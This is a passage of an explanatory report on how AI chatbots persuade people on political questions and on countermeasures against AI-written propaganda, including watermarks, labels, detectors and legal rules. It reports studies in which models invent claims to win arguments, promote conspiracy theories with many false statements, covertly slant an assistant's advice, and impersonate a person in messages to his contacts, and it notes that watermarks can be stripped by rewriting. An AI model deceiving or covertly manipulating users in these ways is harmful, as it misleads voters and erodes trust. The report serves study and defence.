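The most persuasive settings in the *Science* experiments also made the models less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average setting. Among people who had initially disagreed, the estimated effect was 26.5 points.

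The most persuasive combination produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. An average setting produced 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination, a person therefore saw about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

A likely reason is that a model runs out of facts it has learned well. It can then only say less or start inventing, and the instruction to supply evidence pushes it towards inventing, much as a test that rewards guessing does. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* study and the *Nature* study, said in the *Science News* article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

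The experiments mostly support him. Llama 3.1 405B did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims seem to work about as well as true ones because people can't tell them apart during a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

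The models made an average of 37 claims in these conversations. A reader could check one surprising number, but hardly anyone will stop to check that many. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because people were randomly assigned to the slower version. But the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

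Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making many claims persuades people. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If it is the third, a propagandist could use filler as easily as evidence.

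### Into and out of conspiracy theories

If being true made an argument more persuasive, chatbots should be better at talking people out of conspiracy theories than into them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

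The table shows how far people's beliefs moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

| Model | Change after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
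| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When allowed to lie, the models promoted the theories about as well as they debunked them. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims, which also suggests that lies aren't especially persuasive. GPT-5.2, the fourth newer model, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

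Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only true claims reduced its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model eventually refused to promote the theory. In the others, it was still somewhat persuasive because it selected facts that were true but misleading.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favor. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. Readers of propaganda would not normally get such a correction.

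People were also more reluctant to repeat a conspiracy theory than to believe it. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by just under nine points, which was not statistically significant. Propaganda could therefore change private beliefs without much effect on what people post, and counting posts and shares would not reveal the change.

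Conversations may work less well on recent events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a debunking conversation about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. It raised trust by only 2.2 points more than a plain list of facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

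### A slant in an assistant

In these experiments, people usually discuss an issue with a chatbot designed to change their minds about it. A slanted assistant works differently, because people come to it for help. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted a version of GPT-3.5 whose hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task they played a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

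Democrats who discussed their first budget with the conservative version then cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, although those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. These two comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because noticing the bias and knowing about AI were not assigned at random.

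The study is closer to a persuasive conversation than it first appears. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion of their budget, so they encountered its bias while making that decision. The other task used obscure subjects on which few people have firm views, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage.

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting what to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer, which changed the opinions they expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only suggestions they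 agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from.

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from an eight-week field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For one group, the assistant looked for natural openings, such as a question about jobs, to argue in passing against the person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A second group used an ordinary assistant. A third group also used an ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about the policy.

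The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a tenth as much, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero.

Low exposure explains part of the difference. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The measured effect was less than a fifth of that, so the hidden persuader's arguments must also have been much weaker. The sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words in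 a conversation with the hidden persuader and 212 in the open one.

People who used the covertly slanted assistant also found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its assistant argue more forcefully, but more users would probably notice the slant.

### From an experiment to an election

Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The open conversation moved a net 21 people in every 100 to the side the chatbot argued for, and hidden persuasion moved one. We can use these figures to estimate roughly what each method might achieve in a real vote.

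Suppose a state has a million voters, evenly split on a proposal. A campaign launches a chatbot that openly argues for the proposal, and 2% of the 500,000 opponents, or 10,000 people, have a full conversation with it a month before the vote. Of these, 21%, or 2,100 people, become supporters. If a third of the effect lasts until the vote, as in the American candidate experiment, about 700 remain.

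Now suppose a company slants an assistant used by 200,000 of the opponents, or 40%. If the assistant moves 1% of those users by election day, the company gains 2,000 votes. Someone who applied the result of the open conversation to every user would have predicted 42,000 votes.

Each person who changes sides alters the margin by two votes, so the campaign's chatbot would change the margin by 0.14% of all votes and the company's assistant by 0.4%. Either shift would matter only in a very close contest. The assistant is less persuasive per person but has the larger total effect because it reaches twenty times as many people. This is a reason to watch companies that already have a large audience, even if they influence each user only slightly.

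The 2% and 40% are invented, and the effect of hidden persuasion is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, or from 3,200 votes lost to 7,400 gained in this example. Ordinary use would probably produce a smaller effect, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economic subjects. But the effect could also be larger, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and a company could train its model to be more persuasive.

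### Attention, time and rival messages

Most persuasion experiments pay participants for their attention, which probably inflates the results. Conversations in the 2026 contest with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long discussing a policy with a stranger's chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. People who do raise politics also tend to be the most engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

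Most of the effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues gave no clear sign that hidden persuasion built up over time, though repetition might sustain an effect in the many campaigns that last longer than one conversation.

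Participants in experiments usually hear only one side, unlike voters, who hear several. If two campaigns with equally good chatbots reach the same voters, much of their influence may cancel out, and the advantage goes to whichever campaign reaches more people. Propaganda should have more effect when nobody rebuts it, as with an invented story about a regional count of postal votes.

Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to offer little protection against it. Voters in the candidate experiments were persuaded even though they knew they were talking to an AI meant to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but they cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People may react differently when they think the AI is politically biased, though those who noticed the bias in the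 budget task were still swayed by it.

An AI that assumes a false identity could be more persuasive than one that simply isn't labeled as an AI. Participants in these experiments talked to strangers or to an assistant they had used for a few months at most. Messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so the results may understate the influence of an AI that impersonates a friend. The MEK's agent did this when it wrote to an activist's contacts in his style.

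## Which countermeasures work against which kind of falsehood?

A language model's falsehoods can be invented, absorbed or deliberate. A model invents a falsehood when it lacks a fact and guesses. It absorbs one when it learns or retrieves somebody else's false text. A falsehood is deliberate when the model's operator wants it. Most countermeasures help against only one of these kinds, and some show only that a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true.

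### Declining to answer

Abstention works against invented falsehoods. Open rubrics would reward it, and checking whether two answers agree can help decide when to abstain without much computation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two other methods using Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model without web search. One method was training the model itself to say "I don't know", and the other was leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide whether to show its answer.

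Each question came with a confidence threshold, *τ*. A right answer earned 1 − *τ* points, a wrong one lost *τ* points, and declining earned zero, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above *τ*. The table gives results for 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
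| Model told the threshold | 79% | 43% |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20% | 23% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 14.5% |

Per 1,000 questions, the selector gave about 296 fewer wrong answers than the model that was only told the threshold, but also 189 fewer right ones. The true error rates are lower than those in the table because the grading program accepted only exact matches. In a review of 62 answers it had marked wrong, 40 were right. The selector still did better than the filter after those corrections.

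It did much worse on a second set of questions, for which it had no training. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so it would have scored better by declining every question. Training the model itself gave inconsistent results. The training compares several attempts at the same question, and if every attempt is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally and so doesn't teach the model when to decline.

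None of this helps much against propaganda that a model has absorbed and is confident about.

### Sources and citations

Retrieval gives a model facts it would otherwise have to invent, and quotations let readers check them. In 2022 Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support each answer with a passage from a web page. Raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions plausible and supported. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figure rose to 90%. But on questions about popular misconceptions, it sometimes supported a false claim with a real quotation, so checking a citation can expose a fact the model invented but not an error in the cited page.

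Strict checking would also remove true statements. NPR reports that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews were fabricated and that the rest just lacked a citation.

Chatbots need to use better sources to reduce absorbed falsehoods. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have caused the failures, or obscure stories may have had few other sources. Blocking known sites is at best a partial remedy, since some chatbots that stopped citing the Pravda network kept repeating its claims from other sources.

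### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to remove propaganda before a model learns it. Meta told NPR that its protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from", but it didn't describe the filters or give results.

A list of banned websites would remove little of the Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX, because most of it came from outside known government and news sites. Removing documents that match a collection of scripted articles would catch more, but it requires having the scripts, and it would also remove independent reports that quote them at length.

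The best evidence that filtering can work comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to these weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so a filtered chatbot could presumably still repeat propaganda it finds by searching.

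Political slant is also harder to remove than technical knowledge. A general chatbot doesn't need instructions for making a pathogen, but it does need information about the Chinese government, and someone has to decide which accounts of that government to keep.

### Training a model not to write propaganda

Developers can also train a model to avoid writing propaganda when a user asks for it. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) first asked three models for propaganda articles on 1,000 topics and used a trained classifier to judge the results. It classed 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Other models, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt not to produce propaganda left its figure at 99%.

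The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same topic, one neutral and one propagandistic. They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the neutral article to the other one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once, by minimising

loss = *L* − *λ* log σ(log [odds(neutral) / odds(propaganda)])

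where *L* is the ordinary prediction error on the neutral article, odds means *P*/(1 − *P*) for the probability *P* that the model gives to an article, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the weight of the comparison. The loss stays high as long as the model finds the propaganda version comparatively likely.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Manipulative techniques per article |
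|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The 10% of ORPO articles that the classifier still flagged as propaganda could be mostly false alarms, because it also flagged 14.4% of the articles that the original model wrote when asked for neutral text. When two people checked 50 of the ORPO articles, one found a single propaganda article and the other found none.

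But the classifier responds to style, counting loaded language, name-calling, exaggeration, flag-waving and appeals to fear. The economics answers that Graham and colleagues used to slant GPT-4.1 were dry and factually defensible, so it would probably not flag them. Chatbots also seem to persuade people mainly by making many factual claims, which this training does not address. The training makes a model worse at writing crude propaganda, but nobody has shown that the calmer articles persuade fewer people.

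The method also works only if the operator wants it or can't avoid it. A company can apply it to a closed model, but someone who downloads Llama can use the original version or retrain the model to undo the change.

### Fact-checks that models can find

Publishing reliable pages should help, because chatbots pick up falsehoods most easily where such pages are scarce. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who led the study of DCWeekly, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about the same claims once the articles enter its training data. In Full Fact's August test, chatbots made fewer errors after the charity had published its corrections, which suggests that corrections also help when chatbots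 retrieve information.

One fact-check can help readers in many languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been refuted only in Turkish. A chatbot found the refutation and summarised it for him.

Fact-checks arrive late. A chatbot with web search can use a fact-check on the day it appears, but a model can't learn from it until the next round of training. Neither search nor training helps in the first hours of a rumour, before a fact-check has been published. Publishers also need money to write fact-checks. Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary search results by more than a third, and in 2025 Meta ended the programme that paid American fact-checkers to review posts. AI companies could pay for fact-checks themselves, since their products depend on them.

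Users can also follow Caulfield's advice and ask a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources again and summarising them. He says the second answer is usually better, but he bases this on his experience as an expert and gave no test results. The wording of the request probably matters. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those questions supplied no evidence and encouraged the model to change its answer, whereas Caulfield's request directs it back to the sources. Neither kind of prompt can help if every source is false.

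### AI labels

Labelling a text as AI-generated is meant to stop people from mistaking it for a person's work, but it doesn't show whether the text is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

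Labels seem even less effective against arguments. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages changed opinions by about the same amount in every group.

Labels may still limit how far a text spreads. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI made it. But this drop would mostly affect honest publishers, since propagandists are unlikely to label their work. If labels become common, readers may also take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the text.

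### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern invisible to readers that software can detect. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When a model has several plausible choices for the next token, the method slightly favours some of them according to a secret key. Software with the key can check whether a text contains those choices more often than expected by chance. In a 2024 trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

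Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts because the pattern is statistical. Suppose a key marks half of all possible tokens as favoured, and a watermarked text contains 60% favoured tokens instead of the 50% expected by chance. If the software flags any text with at least 60%, it will wrongly flag about 0.3% of unmarked texts with 200 tokens, but about 10% of those with 50. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the European code on marking, says watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words (Uuk). Most social media posts are shorter than that, and many known propaganda operations wrote such posts.

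Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes two more weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges. Heavy rewriting or mixing in other text can make the watermark undetectable, so a propagandist could have an unwatermarked open-weight model rewrite Claude's output. Text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated may also carry the watermark. A watermark therefore shows that someone used a particular model, which can help trace a careless operator but is poor evidence that a text is misleading.

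Readers also need a way to check for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detection service that is open to selected users, with wider access planned. Other companies will use their own watermarks, so until they share a detector, a text without one company's watermark may still come from another company's model.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Some detectors look for typical features of machine-written text instead of a watermark, so they can in principle recognise the output of any model. Early ones were unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays.

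The best detectors have since improved a great deal. When Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025, one commercial product, Pangram, rarely missed machine-written text or flagged human text, even when passages were very short or had been altered to evade detection. But detectors have to keep up with new models, and even a small error rate matters on a large platform. If 2% of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of human posts will flag 18,000 machine-written posts and 9,800 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged posts will be human. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of human posts, about one in twenty flagged posts will be human.

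Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not separate propaganda from a shop's advertisement or a letter that an immigrant had asked a chatbot to improve. It would be more useful for finding groups of accounts that investigators can then examine in other ways.

### Closing accounts

AI companies act against deliberate propaganda mainly by closing accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations. Such counts don't show whether the operations stopped. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and CopyCop seems to have moved to models on its own servers.

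Bans can still be worthwhile if the operation switches to a worse model. For instance, the stray messages from CopyCop's own model make its fake newspapers easier to recognise. The investigations that lead to bans are also a main source of public knowledge about how these operations work.

### The duties in Europe's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act turns labels and watermarks into legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain three that apply to text:

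- Companies that provide chatbots and AI agents must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent should also disclose whom it is acting for.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable format and give people who may see it a way to detect the mark. Standard editing tools are exempt.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest must visibly disclose this. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility.

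The duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the extra time for systems already on the market to add machine-readable marks ended on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland opened the EU's first national AI enforcement office on October 28, and that officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking.

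Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, were not on the list, but they must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

Under the guidelines, the exception for reviewed text requires at least a check of the facts, not just a quick look at the grammar. A site like DCWeekly, which published the model's own notes by mistake, would have to label its articles. The law also covers operators outside Europe who expect Europeans to read their text, so it would cover those behind CopyCop's fake French newspapers. But an operator in Moscow has little reason to comply. A state broadcaster with a named editor could claim the exception, and a regulator would then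 have to show that the review was not genuine.

Article 50 doesn't require a text to be true or balanced. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it doesn't require social networks to label what others post. The European Commission only encourages networks to preserve the marks. The Digital Services Act lists labelling of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures for very large platforms, but that provision doesn't mention text.

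### China's labels

China gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling rules, which the internet regulator and three other government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. AI services must add a visible label to generated text and a hidden label to the metadata of files. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check files for the hidden label and mark a post as AI-generated if they find it, possibly AI-generated if they don't but the user has declared it, and suspected AI-generated if they find only other signs of AI. The rules also ban maliciously removing or forging labels.

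Platform checks can cover content from models that don't label their output. However, text copied out of a file loses its metadata, and a user can ask a service to omit the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the output. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules also don't cover the scripted news that made models more favourable to the Chinese government, because people wrote it.

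### Neutrality by order

The United States has tried to regulate political slant, but only in models that the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and their developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

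In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones, and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Sellers can use documents such as usage policies and model descriptions to show that they comply. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violates the principles, the seller may have to pay for removing the model.

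Critics object that such a rule can impose its own slant. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, along with ideas such as systemic racism, and gives no comparable example from the right. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to move its answers to the right on those subjects. If it uses the same model for its public chatbot, the public will get those answers too.

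There is also no agreed test of neutrality. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately balanced economics answers still moved it somewhat to the right, and the wording of a question can change how strongly a model supports a factual position. An official who judges neutrality by a few sample answers will have wide discretion. The requirement to make built-in judgments visible is easier to defend, because users can judge a slant for themselves and the government doesn't have to define the political centre. It would apply equally to a left-leaning chatbot and to Gab's Arya if an agency bought either.

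### Models that nobody can recall

Courts can hold a provider liable for some of what its chatbot writes, and the provider can retrain the chatbot, change its sources or close a customer's account. It has no such control over a copy of an open-weight model running on a propagandist's server, where the owner can disable watermarking as easily as refusals. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers open-source AI systems, but the European Commission interprets it as not covering a model published on its own, and only encourages developers to build marking into such models. A propagandist who turns the model into a working system must mark its output, but is unlikely to comply.

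Propagandists still need readers and usually depend on other companies to reach them. A social network can close a group of accounts because one operator secretly controls them all, without proving that a machine wrote their posts or that the posts are false. Search engines and chatbots can stop recommending a network of copied sites, and advertising exchanges can stop paying for visits to them. These measures also work against propaganda written by people. They suit the known operations well, since Rybar's posts did well only on accounts that already had followers, and most AI-written news sites get their income from automated advertising.

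These countermeasures are weaker where the operator can reach readers without going through such a company, as Radio Lengo Songo does by broadcasting from its own station, or where the company can't see the pattern. An agent that imitates an activist in private messages may look like one ordinary user, and a thousand well-made personas may look like a thousand unrelated people. A platform that removes accounts too readily will also silence real people who agree with one another, so it needs evidence that the accounts are under common control and a way for users to appeal.
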